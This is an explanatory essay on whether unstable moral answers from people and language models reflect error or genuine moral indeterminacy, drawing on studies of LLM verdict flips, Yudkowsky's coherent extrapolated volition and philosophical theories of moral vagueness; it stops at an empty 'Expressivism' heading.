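# Unstable moral answers: error or moral indeterminacy?

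## What an unstable moral answer is, and four ways to explain it

A moral answer is unstable when it changes although nothing that should affect it has changed. For example, someone rewords the question or reorders the arguments, and the answer changes from "permissible" to "wrong". Both people and language models give unstable answers. Such instability would matter a good deal for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very advanced AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more the people they wish to be (Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* is a short account). If such an AI gave unstable answers, its computation might have gone wrong, or the question might have no determinate answer.

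In an invented example, engineers ask an AI whether humanity, after ideal reflection, would permit a certain policy. They ask 20 times, varying only the wording and the order of the arguments, and the AI answers yes 12 times and no 8 times. They then ask 20 more times without varying anything, and it answers yes 19 times and no once. No present system, including language models, computes anyone's idealized values, so experiments on language models can help interpret an unstable answer but cannot show what ideal reflection would conclude.

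Each change of order or wording in the example is a perturbation, which is a change in how someone asks or processes a question. A perturbation is morally irrelevant if it should not change the right answer. A flip is a change of verdict between two versions of the same question, and the flip rate is the share of comparisons with a flip. The noise floor is how often the verdict changes when someone repeats the identical question.

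Twenty runs make 190 pairs. In the varied batch, 96 pairs disagree (12 × 8), a flip rate of about 51%. In the identical batch, 19 pairs disagree, a noise floor of 10%. Random noise alone is unlikely to produce both results. The 40 runs contain nine "no" answers. If the perturbations had no effect, those nine would fall at random across the two batches, and eight or more would land in the varied batch only about 1% of the time.

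The design still has a gap, because the engineers measured the noise floor on only one version of the question. Another version might get both yes and no answers when they repeat it word for word. To find out, they would have to run each of the 20 versions several times.

Published work needs the same care. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault, and gave edited versions to four language models. Small surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. The noise floor, which is the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree, ranged from about 4% to 13% depending on the model. They therefore treat the surface flips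 as largely noise and the point-of-view flips as a real effect. The conclusion about point of view looks safe, but some of the surface flips may also be real, because the noise floor is probably too high for this comparison. It counts any disagreement among three runs, whereas the flip rate compares one new verdict with the most common of those three, and three runs have more chances to disagree than a single comparison has.

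The engineers in the example accept only yes or no, a forced choice that leaves no way to answer "indeterminate". *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention* (Dougherty 2016) compares this predicament to having to put a borderline-red tile on either a pile of red tiles or a pile of tiles that are not red. An observer who saw only the piles could not tell whether the sorter had been careless or had been careful with a borderline tile.

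The response format affects whether models give a verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the story, with no instructions, 21.0% of the responses to unedited posts contained no verdict, against 2.0% or fewer under two formats that asked for one. (The 21.0% is approximate because another model sorted the free text into categories.) But when models are offered a third option, they may rarely use it. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) had language models judge which of two arguments was better, in both orders, and allowed them to declare a tie. The smaller model did not settle on a winner in 33.5% of pairs, but it declared a tie in only 3.6%. In nearly all the other unsettled pairs, its preference changed when the order changed.

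### Four explanations

Random error is chance variation in the method. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different outputs. This error has no consistent direction, so it averages out over more runs. In the example, it explains the single no among the identical runs, which suggests it also explains about one of the eight no's in the varied batch.

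Systematic error arises when the method responds to something it should ignore. Suppose the AI favours whichever side it reads last, and the case against the policy came last in most of the runs that ended in "no". More runs of the same kind would reproduce this bias. Wording can also cause systematic error without an obvious pattern. One version may produce "no" every time and another "yes" every time, with no visible feature to explain the difference. Running each version repeatedly would show that the answer depends on the wording.

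In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, irrelevant mood-setting passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. Some of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. For one small model, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the moral choice on these easy questions by more than 30% on average. Mood can't explain the whole drop, because every kind of passage lowered that model's score, including pleasant ones, and the largest average gap between unpleasant and neutral passages in any of the models was only a little over 10%. Whatever the role of mood, the models responded to something irrelevant, and their answers can't have changed because the easy questions lacked a right answer.

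*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) extends the error reading to models' moral inconsistency in general. It holds a model to one ethical stance across scenarios that differ only slightly, and counts the remaining contradictions as faults in the model's reasoning. This rules out a switch between moral theories as the explanation, but the slight difference may have mattered morally, or the stance may leave the case open.

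A perturbation may also have changed something morally relevant. If one of the engineers' rewordings replaced "discourage" with "prevent", it described a different policy, and the AI may have answered both questions correctly. The same problem arises in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's careful study. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that every one kept the core conflict, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a new point of view can alter how intentional an act seems or how close the people seem, and that this can matter morally. One of their surface edits deleted a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image. At least three of the four models then changed their verdict, and it is hard to be confident that the sentence was irrelevant.

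The remaining explanation is that the question is indeterminate, meaning that it has no determinate answer, not just that nobody knows the answer. Dougherty imagines a neighbourhood with no custom about how late a noisy party may go on. Noise at 8pm is clearly permissible and noise at 3am clearly is not, but no exact moment seems to separate the two. A party that is noisy until 11.30pm may be a borderline case, where "permissible" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Gamester also thinks there are borderline cases of permissibility, in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*. Theories differ on what a borderline case is, and some philosophers hold that there is always a hidden answer.

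Conflicting moral intuitions could also be a source of indeterminacy, besides vague words. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *arguments for moral indefinability* suggests that some of our moral intuitions cannot all be satisfied together, and that appealing to idealized reflection leaves the idealized self with the same problem. In the 20-run example, humanity after reflection might neither clearly permit nor clearly forbid the policy. The AI must still say yes or no, and the order of the arguments may be enough to determine its answer.

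More than one of these explanations can be true at once. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues sorted 15,000 pairs of arguments by how strongly human raters had preferred one to the other. Their larger model changed its preference with the order of the arguments in 16.6% of the pairs that people rated almost equal, and in 2.6% of the pairs where people had a strong favourite. For the smaller model, the figures were 35.1% and 22.7%. The pairs with a strong favourite work like control questions, which have an agreed answer and are used to measure how often a method errs. The smaller model flipped on more than a fifth of these pairs, so it has a fault that isn't caused by hard questions. Both models flipped more often when the arguments were close in merit, so the difficulty of the comparison also contributed. The study tested judgments of argument quality, not of right and wrong, but a moral test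 could separate the general fault from the effect of difficulty in the same way.

The causes can also combine to affect a single verdict. A slight bias towards the last argument presented does little harm on a clear question, because the reasons on one side outweigh it. On an open question the same bias may decide the verdict, in which case the verdict would not have flipped without both the bias and the openness of the question.

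### Ignorance, disagreement and close calls

Ignorance is one of three other things that look like indeterminacy. Dougherty illustrates ordinary uncertainty with a driver who feels a bump and wonders whether it was the neighbour's pet. There is a fact about what the driver hit, and looking at the road may reveal it. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* also describes Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing his interest in string. Even knowing his date of birth to the second would not tell us whether he is still a kitten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* attributes ignorance to our incomplete means of answering a question, and true borderline cases to incompleteness in the question itself.

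Disagreement between people is also different from indeterminacy. If the guests at a 3am party insist that it is harming nobody and the neighbours it keeps awake disagree, the neighbours can simply be right. Indeterminacy can also exist without disagreement, since two people who look at Cornelius will probably soon agree that he is a borderline case. Dougherty reports the suggestion that such people fail to agree on whether he is a kitten without disagreeing about it. Similarly, a 12-to-8 split between the 20 runs does not measure how people are divided. If reflection left 60% of humanity in favour of the policy and 40% against, a sound method could give that same 60/40 division in every run.

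A close call is a question with a determinate answer for which the considerations are almost balanced. If two flats are alike except that one has a slightly lower rent, the cheaper one is slightly better. A small improvement to the other option helps distinguish a close call from indeterminacy. If the rent of the other flat fell to just below that of the first, the answer would reverse. Dougherty contrasts this with a case where it is vague which of two artists is better, and making one of them slightly more creative would not settle the question. Changes in the answer alone do not distinguish a close call from indeterminacy, because a small error is enough to reverse the answer to a close call too.

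Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, denies that comparisons like the one between the artists are vague. She considers a choice between a career in investment banking and one in interior design, where neither seems better and they do not seem equal. She argues that if it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the question by stipulating that he is, but stipulating that banking is the better career leaves open how the two careers compare. She concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". If she is right, some questions that look indeterminate have a determinate answer, which cannot be given in a format that offers only "better", "worse" and "equal".

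### What turns on the diagnosis

If the eight no's came from an error, the engineers should repair the method and run it again. For instance, they might balance the order of the arguments and see whether the varied runs then agree. If a rewording changed the policy, the method needs no repair, but the engineers have to decide which policy they are asking about. If the question has no determinate answer, repairing the method would not produce one. The correct output would be that there is no determinate answer, and if the method were limited to two verdicts, neither would be correct.

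A wrong diagnosis can do harm in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people who wrongly call a question indeterminate give up inquiry too soon. Its example is the old question of whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat, which many physicists dropped after Ernst Mach ridiculed it as indeterminate. The opposite mistake is to treat an open question as a fault and keep adjusting the AI until it answers yes 20 times out of 20. The answer would then be steady only because of the engineers' adjustments.

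People can sometimes settle a question by agreement when inquiry cannot settle it. In Dougherty's neighbourhood example, the residents could agree unanimously that parties may be noisy until midnight, and a noisy party until 11.30pm would then be clearly permissible. The agreement works because the residents give up claims they had against each other. Such an agreement could not settle the moral status of a developing embryo, because the embryo is not a party to it. An AI that went with the majority of its 20 runs would also be settling the question by decision, but without anyone having agreed to it.

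The engineers may also be unable to tell which situation they are in. As Dougherty points out, the border between determinate and indeterminate cases is itself vague, and bias makes people worse at finding it.

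## Spread, muddle and distance in extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky expected some results to be unpredictable (spread), some to be contradictory (muddle), and some to be too remote from people's present views for them to understand (distance). He called the terms ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they help to separate several things that an unstable answer could mean.

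He introduces volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. If a friend knows the diamond is in box B and still hands him box A, the friend has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him.

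Fred lacks only one fact, but the full proposal idealizes people's thinking and character as well as their knowledge, and supposes that they had grown up further together. The AI would act where the resulting wishes of many people agree, which is why the name includes "coherent". Yudkowsky meant this procedure only as a starting point, which could be rewritten or replaced in line with humanity's extrapolated wishes.

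Steady answers would not show that such a procedure works. He imagines a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. It might give the same answer 20 times out of 20, even though the answer had nothing to do with Fred.

### Spread

An extrapolated volition has spread when it is unpredictable, intractable or random. Yudkowsky's example is whether you will want a banana tomorrow. If the best available prediction is a 30% chance that you will, your volition has spread. He gives three possible reasons for the 30%: the outcome depends on quantum randomness, on facts that are fixed but unknown, or on a computation that is too hard to carry out.

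If the 30% is due to an unknown fact, the predictor is like Dougherty's driver who felt a bump. There is an answer, and finding the fact would replace the 30% with a yes or a no.

An intractable computation can have a fixed answer too. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (Yudkowsky 2008) mentions a simple computing machine with six states and two symbols that writes a row of 1s and then stops. The number of 1s has 1,440 digits. Nobody could find that number by watching the machine run, but the machine's rules determine it exactly.

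Yudkowsky similarly thinks of a person's morality as a compact specification whose results the person cannot see directly. In his example, Bob says that abortion is wrong, but he may be mistaken about what his morality implies. For example, he may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or his Christian upbringing may still affect how he weighs the considerations, although he no longer accepts it as a valid influence. Bob could therefore change his mind every week while the answer his morality implies stayed the same.

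The comparison with the machine shows that a hidden answer is possible, but not that every moral question has one. The machine's rules fix every step, whereas "think about it for longer" leaves open the order in which Bob should hear the arguments. If each order would lead him to a different view, the specification has no single result. Arbital acknowledges that even phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden.

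Quantum randomness differs from the other two sources because more information or computing power would not remove it. Yudkowsky accepts that, because of it, a definite answer may not exist even in principle. The missing answer would be about which option the person would choose, though the chance of each choice could still be definite. This would not by itself show that the moral question was open, since a quantum event in someone's brain could lead them to do something plainly wrong. The missing answer matters more on the theory of ethics that Arbital links to the proposal, in which "right" refers to what an idealized version of the speaker would want. If there is no definite fact about what that version would want, there may be no definite fact about what is right.

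Spread alone doesn't establish that a question has no answer, because any of the three sources could produce the same 30% figure, and two of them are limits of the predictor.

Spread is also different from a change of answer between runs, because a good predictor can report the same uncertainty every time. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with a proposition. He thinks a whole population may be much easier to predict than any one of its members, so spread could be large for individuals but small for humanity.

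The AI in the 20-run example can say only yes or no, so it must turn its uncertainty into one of those answers. It might simulate one possible future in each run and report what people want there. If people said no in 40% of those futures, the identical batch should also have contained about eight no's. It contained one, and the chance of one or none would be about 1 in 2,000. This kind of spread cannot explain the results unless the wording or order also had an effect.

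Alternatively, the AI might always report the more likely answer. Suppose it estimates a 52% chance of a yes. It would then answer yes each time the question was repeated word for word, but a rewording that lowered the estimate by three points would change the answer to no. The spread would leave the verdict so fragile that a small error could flip it. The engineers could test this by asking for the probability instead of the verdict. If the estimates stayed between 45% and 55%, that would fit a large spread and a small error. If they jumped from 5% to 95%, that would mean the wording or order had a large effect, and spread would explain little.

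### Muddle

Muddle is self-contradiction in a volition. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but complain that you wanted one if you got none. Fred's volition can also be muddled. In Yudkowsky's version, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but he would still be indignant if he found box A empty.

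In muddle, the conflict is in the person. A faultless computation would show in every run that you would reject the banana if you had it and demand it if you did not. Muddle can still produce flips when the only permitted answers are yes and no, because the correct answer to "Would you want the banana if you had one?" is no and the correct answer to "Would you want one if you had none?" is yes.

Something similar may have happened in the 20-run example. Some versions of the question might describe the policy as already in force, and others as a plan. If people would resent the policy once they had it and miss it if they didn't have it, the AI could correctly answer no to the first kind of question and yes to the second. The engineers could check by sorting the 20 versions by this feature. If the no's come mainly from versions that treat the policy as already in force, muddle is a good explanation.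 It is a poor explanation of a flip between two versions that describe the same situation and differ only in the order of the arguments.

A muddled volition may still have an answer, because more reflection might remove the conflict. Fred might drop his demand for box A if he saw that it would leave him indignant. Arbital discusses a harder case, a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to work out what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular.

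That answer might itself vary wildly with how someone explained the circle. If so, Arbital suggests falling back on another standard, such as what the person would pick with all three toppings on offer or what they would enjoy most, or simply letting them choose. This is sensible for pizza, and it avoids having to decide whether the explanations misled the person or the person had no settled preference. It helps less with the policy, because people may disagree about which fallback is fair, and the policy they would enjoy most may not be the one they ought to permit.

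### Distance

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated volition to your present self, and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, you would readily agree with it once it was explained. At a medium distance, you would need a long education and much argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance because he only needs to learn where the diamond is. In Yudkowsky's example of a medium distance, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve and says he decided this because Steve hurts people. An examination of Fred's mind shows that the real reason is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, although Fred would need to change a good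 deal before he agreed.

A greater distance can bring more spread. Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what AI code Fred would write. Fred would need years of learning first, and different quantum events along the way would probably lead him to write different AIs. But he clearly would not want an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips. Reflection can also reduce spread. You may be undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City, while a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia.

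The 12 to 8 split doesn't measure distance, because a remote volition might come out the same in every run and a short-distance one might split evenly. Distance could explain the split if the rewordings changed how far the AI extrapolated. For example, "What would people want if they knew the facts?" requires less extrapolation than "What would people want after a century of moral growth?", and the right answers may differ.

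Distance also affects how the engineers can look for mistakes. If an answer is at a short distance, the engineers can explain it to people and see whether they agree. At a long distance, people would find a correct answer as incomprehensible as a faulty one, so their agreement or puzzlement wouldn't reveal much.

### How the AI should act

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement to counter them. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Spread and muddle reduce coherence, and the AI should do less when there is less coherence.

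Spread, muddle and distance all weaken the case for making something happen more than they weaken the case for preventing it. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He argues that steering humanity into one narrow future takes more influence than ruling one out, so it should require more agreement.

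Where the future course of humanity has significant spread, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. A young system should be more careful still. If spread and muddle become too great, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky accepts that enough spread would defeat the whole proposal, and that the correct result may be that humanity does not want anything coherent. He forbids forcing the procedure to give an answer anyway.

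These rules are useful partly because the AI can follow them without knowing where the spread comes from, but they offer no protection against a steady error. Yudkowsky worries, for example, that having to model people without creating conscious simulations of them could cause systematic biases. A bias that affected every run in the same way would cause no flips, so the AI might act on the result with confidence.

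Within two days of writing the paper, Yudkowsky decided that the rules on coherence and influence belonged mainly to a world that people might later choose to live in. In the starting procedure, they could require so much agreement that humanity would find it hard to replace the programmers' first version with a better one, so he now wanted them there only if they would not make this harder. He seems to have kept the ban on forcing an answer, since it also appears in the questions and answers at the end of the paper.

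### More than one endpoint

The programmers have to start with some definition of volition, which extrapolated people could then improve until it needed no further change. Yudkowsky thought that different starting definitions might all lead to essentially the same endpoint, or to several endpoints, each self-consistent and best by its own standard. If there were several, the AI could look for one that clearly stood out. If none did, his response was "okay. Whatever", as long as humanity ended up with a good place to live. He added that a bird chirping at the programmers' window could also have a huge effect on the future.

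On this view, a morally irrelevant detail could change the outcome without any fault in the computation. For example, two careful teams might start with different definitions and reach different endpoints. But the engineers in the example use one definition in all 40 runs, so his remark does not justify the change in their AI's answer when they reword the question. He also accepts several endpoints for practical reasons, and does not argue that there is no fact about which is best. Philosophers dispute whether idealized reflection has a single endpoint.

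If the first definition does not produce a coherent result, Yudkowsky would allow a small search for one that does. The programmers might vary how far the AI extrapolates and try the steps of the procedure in two different orders. They would have to accept the first result that was good enough, and someone would have to check that it made sense. Arbital warns against making a dozen attempts, because the one that finally passed would probably still have flaws that were merely hidden.

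Arbital also suggests how to recognise a bad definition of extrapolated volition. If extrapolated people agree that they do not want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but differ over pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from the first and leave the toppings alone. If the procedure finds no agreement even about the paperclips, the definition is probably at fault. The engineers could use an equally obvious question as a control, putting it to their AI with the same changes of wording and order before drawing any conclusion about the policy.

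In an August 2008 comment, Yudkowsky later put the main principle more briefly, writing that a Friendly AI, his term for a safe and beneficial AI, "should only act on the coherent parts". LessWrong's wiki entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which shares the paper's title, quotes this line. In the same comment, he denied ever having said that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome. He applied the principle even to one extrapolated person, saying that if the person's reflection could lead to several conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them itself.

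This fits his earlier acceptance of several endpoints. The programmers cannot avoid choosing a starting definition, but an AI that then finds several possible outcomes does not have to pick one. In the 20-run example, the AI should report that its answer is unsettled and refer the policy to the engineers. But if the policy has a deadline, waiting for people to decide may have the same effect as rejecting it.

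## Theories of moral indeterminacy and what each says about changing answers

Philosophers who write about moral indeterminacy usually begin with a sorites series, a sequence of cases that each differ only slightly from the next. In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) describes a series in which one person's arm is amputated to save a growing number of other lives. The amputation is wrong if it saves one life and permissible if it saves a billion, but no number in between seems to mark the point at which it becomes permissible.

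The series leads to a paradox. One extra life never seems to make the difference between wrong and permissible, so if the amputation is wrong for some number of lives, it should also be wrong for that number plus one. Repeating this step 999,999,999 times, starting from one life, leads to the false conclusion that the amputation is wrong even for a billion. The obvious way out is to reject the step, but in ordinary logic that means accepting that at some number one extra life does make the difference.

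The numbers in the middle of the series are borderline cases of permissibility. Schoenfield gives two more series. Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park, may look away for one second but not for five minutes. Cheryl wants an abortion because the pregnancy would make her miss a holiday with friends. Schoenfield assumes that this reason is good enough one day into the pregnancy but not nine months in, though she accepts that people may dispute any particular case.

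Borderline cases can also arise without a scale of lives, seconds or days. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) supposes that a morally responsible person is rational, governs herself and can act on moral considerations. Someone with only two of these features might be a borderline case.

Under some moral theories, no act is borderline permissible. One of Schoenfield's examples is a form of utilitarianism that always requires the act producing the most total pleasure and treats these totals as exactly comparable. Another is a theory that ranks acts only as better or worse, not as permissible or wrong. So whether humanity's extrapolated volition would contain borderline cases depends partly on which moral views people would hold after reflection.

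Suppose an AI has to answer yes or no for every number in the amputation series. It must switch from no to yes somewhere, so the switch is not evidence that a boundary exists. If it switches at 400 lives under one wording and at 900 under another, it gives conflicting answers for the 500 numbers from 400 to 899. Theories of vagueness disagree about how many of those answers are mistakes.

### Epistemicism

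Epistemicists hold that the series has a sharp boundary but that we cannot know where it is. Dougherty finds what looks like an early version of this view in Samuel Clarke's lectures of 1704–5. Clarke compared right and wrong to two colours that run into each other so gradually that even a skilled eye cannot tell where one ends. He thought right and wrong were still as different as black and white, and that hard cases were rare.

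Epistemicism's main attraction is that it keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is true or false. It also solves the paradox, because one extra life makes the difference at exactly one number. The epistemicist must explain why nobody can find this number. The philosopher Timothy Williamson offers an explanation for the word "bald". Suppose people are bald if they have fewer than 3,832 hairs on their scalp. Someone who guessed this limit would be right but would not know it, because the limit depends on how people use the word. If people had used it slightly differently, the limit might have been 3,831, and the same guess would have been wrong.

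Many philosophers find it incredible that our messy habits of speech could fix such an exact limit. Dougherty points out in *Vague Value* that moral words may avoid this objection, and compares them with "orangutan". If nature divides orangutans from other apes, our word can refer to that exact group even though nobody knows where the group ends. If robust moral realism is right, and moral properties are part of the basic structure of the world whatever anyone thinks about them, then "wrong" could refer to an exact property in the same way.

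Exact numbers in ethics can still sound absurd. In *Moral Vagueness*, Constantinescu finds it comic that Socrates, in Plato's *Republic*, says the just and the unjust man differ by 729 in pleasure and pain. A comic claim may still be true, but a more serious problem is that some moral facts could not guide anyone. Dougherty imagines that you have promised to be at a restaurant at 7pm and are running late. If your duty to take a taxi ended at a fare of exactly $35.41, no amount of reflection would reveal this, so you could not act on it. Some philosophers think a moral fact must be capable of guiding action, and they would deny that such a cutoff exists.

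Dougherty also considers how many milliseconds of pleasure would compensate someone for a broken toe. If there is an exact minimum, one millisecond less turns a permissible act into a wrong one. He concludes that epistemicists may have to attach less importance to the difference between permissible and wrong. This seems acceptable near the boundary, where an epistemicist can say that the wrong act is barely wrong.

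Schoenfield objects to applying Williamson's explanation to morality. She imagines Cheryl and her partner agonizing over an abortion at 150 days when an anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". They are experts in the philosophy of language, and after a night analysing the data they work out that the word applies to the abortion and are relieved. Schoenfield thinks nobody could settle a moral question this way, but if small changes in usage move the boundary of what counts as "permissible", it should be possible in principle.

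Schoenfield also considers Roy Sorensen's suggestion that we are ignorant of borderline truths because nothing in the world makes them true, which leaves us without contact with anything that would reveal them. She replies that this may explain our ignorance of truths that could have been otherwise, but that moral truths are plausibly necessary. Another explanation of our ignorance is that something like a lottery fixes the exact meaning of a vague word. Schoenfield asks why the result of a lottery should give Cheryl any reason to have or not have an abortion.

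Hawthorne (2022), *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that the recent objections fail. His reply to the anthropologist story appears in Wen (2024), *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*. Cheryl might learn from usage data which property "permissible" refers to without learning whether the abortion has that property. For instance, she might learn that the word refers to what nobody could reasonably reject, and still not know whether anyone could reasonably reject her abortion. The reply works less well if she can learn directly from the data which acts the word covers, because she would then have nothing left to find out. Domosławski (2022) also defends an epistemicist account of how moral words get their meaning.

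On epistemicism, if an AI answers both yes and no to the same borderline question, one of the answers is false. If the boundary in the amputation series is at 600 lives, then of the 500 numbers on which the AI flipped, it answered falsely on 200 under the first wording (400 to 599) and on the other 300 under the second (600 to 899). The AI may still have reasoned as well as anyone could, because nothing it could learn would point to 600. Even if the engineers made it always switch at the same number, they could not check whether that number was right. Hawthorne allows that an omniscient being would know the boundary, so on his view the limit lies in human knowledge.

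### Semantic accounts

Semantic accounts place the vagueness in language. In the philosopher David Lewis's version, we have never bothered to settle which of several precise meanings a vague word has. Supervaluationism, the best-known theory of this kind, counts a statement as determinately true if it is true on every admissible way of making the words precise, and determinately false if it is false on all of them.

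Suppose the admissible meanings of "permissible" put the boundary in the amputation series anywhere from 300 to 1,000 lives. On all of these meanings, amputating is wrong to save one life and permissible to save a billion. Amputating to save 700 lives is permissible on some meanings and wrong on others, so neither answer is determinately true.

Supervaluationists solve the paradox by pointing out that every precise meaning sets a number at which one extra life makes the difference. So it is true that such a number exists, although no particular number is determinately the one. Critics find this hard to accept because a claim that something exists normally requires an example. Supervaluationists can answer that they have no example to give because speakers never chose a number.

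The same reasoning applies to a flip. On each precise meaning, either the yes or the no for 700 lives is false. A standard supervaluationist should therefore agree that one of the two answers is false, but deny that there is a fact about which one. So neither run has determinately made a mistake, though a run would be mistaken if it added that the answer was determinately yes or determinately no. Wen's version instead allows "permissible" and "impermissible" to have separate boundaries with a gap between them, and in the gap neither answer is true or false.

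Both of the AI's switching points, 400 and 900, are inside the admissible range, so under each wording it answered as though it had adopted one admissible meaning. If a third wording made it switch at 50, its answers for the numbers from 50 to 299 would be determinately false. A semantic account can therefore still find errors in an unstable method. (The edges of the admissible range are themselves vague, which makes errors near them harder to identify.)

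Schoenfield argues that semantic accounts cannot work for a robust moral realist. She imagines a community called Liberal, which is like ours except that its members readily call it "permissible" for Darryl to look away for 50 seconds, while we readily call it "impermissible". If "permissible" has a slightly different meaning in Liberal, then usage affects what the word refers to, and Cheryl could again settle her question with survey data. The two communities' apparent disagreement about Darryl would also be merely verbal.

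If "permissible" instead means the same in both communities, Schoenfield asks what keeps its meaning fixed. If one precise property suits the word best, the word refers to that property and is not vague. If several are equally suitable, a small difference in usage should make some of them more suitable than the others, and the meaning would shift after all.

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, replies that only some aspects of usage fix the meaning of "wrong". On the theory he adopts, the word refers to whatever makes it most rational to blame people for the acts we call wrong. People in Liberal also blame people for the acts they call wrong, so their word has the same meaning as ours, even if they apply it to slightly different acts.

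The word "wrong" can still be vague, because several precise properties may justify blame equally well. Suppose amputating a bystander's arm to save five people is a borderline case. One property, wrong-1, covers this amputation, and another, wrong-2, does not. Sud finds it incredible that blame would be determinately more rational for one than for the other. The communities' judgements about particular acts do not affect the word's meaning, so they cannot settle which property it refers to.

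Schoenfield had already considered a theory of this kind and argued that it still makes the vagueness a feature of the world. For a realist, even a perfect language would need words for moral properties, and she thinks those words would be vague for the same reason ours are. Sud answers that such a language could have separate words for wrong-1 and wrong-2, even if humans could never learn to speak it. He also invents two words, "elecuark" and "quarton", and stipulates that one refers to electrons and the other to quarks, without saying which is which. It is then indeterminate whether "elecuark" refers to electrons or quarks, although nothing about the particles is indeterminate.

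Sud's reply seems to make a semantic account available to realists, though it commits them to a very large number of precise moral properties with tiny differences between them. Sud admits that realists may not find this attractive, but thinks any realist who treats moral vagueness as semantic has to accept it.

Wen instead lets the meaning of "permissible" shift with usage and rejects the anthropologist argument. Following a reply by Abasnezhad, Wen argues that usage contributes to what a word means without fully determining it, much as human activity contributes to global warming without controlling the result. This is true, but it may not remove the difficulty. If Cheryl already knew the other factors, the survey could still complete her inquiry, and it would be just as odd for a moral question to depend on it. Wen claims only that the account is compatible with a minimal form of moral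 realism.

The vagueness might also come from a non-moral word. Dougherty discusses the idea that whether one may destroy a nineteen-week embryo is a borderline question because the embryo is a borderline case of a person. He considers this explanation workable but controversial, since it assumes that what moral words refer to depends on what certain descriptive words refer to. In the 20-run example, a vague description of the policy could have a similar effect. The engineers could make the description more precise and ask again, but they would then be asking about a more specific policy.

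### Ontic vagueness

Ontic vagueness is vagueness in the world itself. Schoenfield tests for it, following the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, by considering whether the vagueness would remain if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. She argues that moral vagueness passes this test if robust moral realism is true. She reaches this conclusion by rejecting the epistemic and semantic accounts, and does not offer a positive defence of ontic vagueness.

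The main objection is that ontic vagueness makes no sense. *Locating Vagueness* quotes Bertrand Russell's view that only representations, such as language, can be vague or precise. A blurred photograph of a house does not show that the house is blurred. Defenders reply that they can state the view clearly. On the version by Barnes and J. Robert G. Williams, the amputation for 700 lives is either permissible or not, and the world does not determine which. Schoenfield also allows readers who reject ontic vagueness to take her argument as a reason to give up either robust realism or moral vagueness.

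Because she argues by elimination, her conclusion is only as strong as her case against the other accounts. Hawthorne and Sud have each given realists a way to resist it. Her argument still shows that realists cannot simply apply the usual account of "bald" to "wrong".

On an ontic account, as on supervaluationism, neither a yes nor a no for 700 lives is determinately true. The theories differ over what an omniscient AI that spoke a perfectly precise language could say. If epistemicism is true, the AI could name the number at which the amputation becomes permissible. If a semantic account is true, it could replace "permissible" with hundreds of precise words and give a definite answer for each, but it would have no reason to treat any one of them as what we meant. If the vagueness is ontic, it would know every fact about the amputation and still have no answer to give.

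Schoenfield's argument applies only to robust realists, which limits its relevance to extrapolated volition. Arbital links Yudkowsky's proposal to a theory of ethics that bases moral facts on people's idealized attitudes. Dougherty calls such theories stance-dependent in *Vague Value*, and gives the example of Lewis's theory of value, on which something is valuable to you if you would desire to desire it once you were fully informed and had vividly imagined it. If that desire would be vague, it may be vague whether the thing is valuable.

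Dougherty thinks this explanation has some promise but needs more work. The most developed theory of vague attitudes, by Stephen Schiffer, concerns partial beliefs, such as a half-belief that a man with thinning hair is bald, but Lewis's theory needs vague desires. If philosophers can make sense of vague desires, an AI could model a person's idealized desires perfectly and still find no definite yes or no among them. If the AI were forced to choose, its answer would depend on something other than the person's desires.

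### Expressivism

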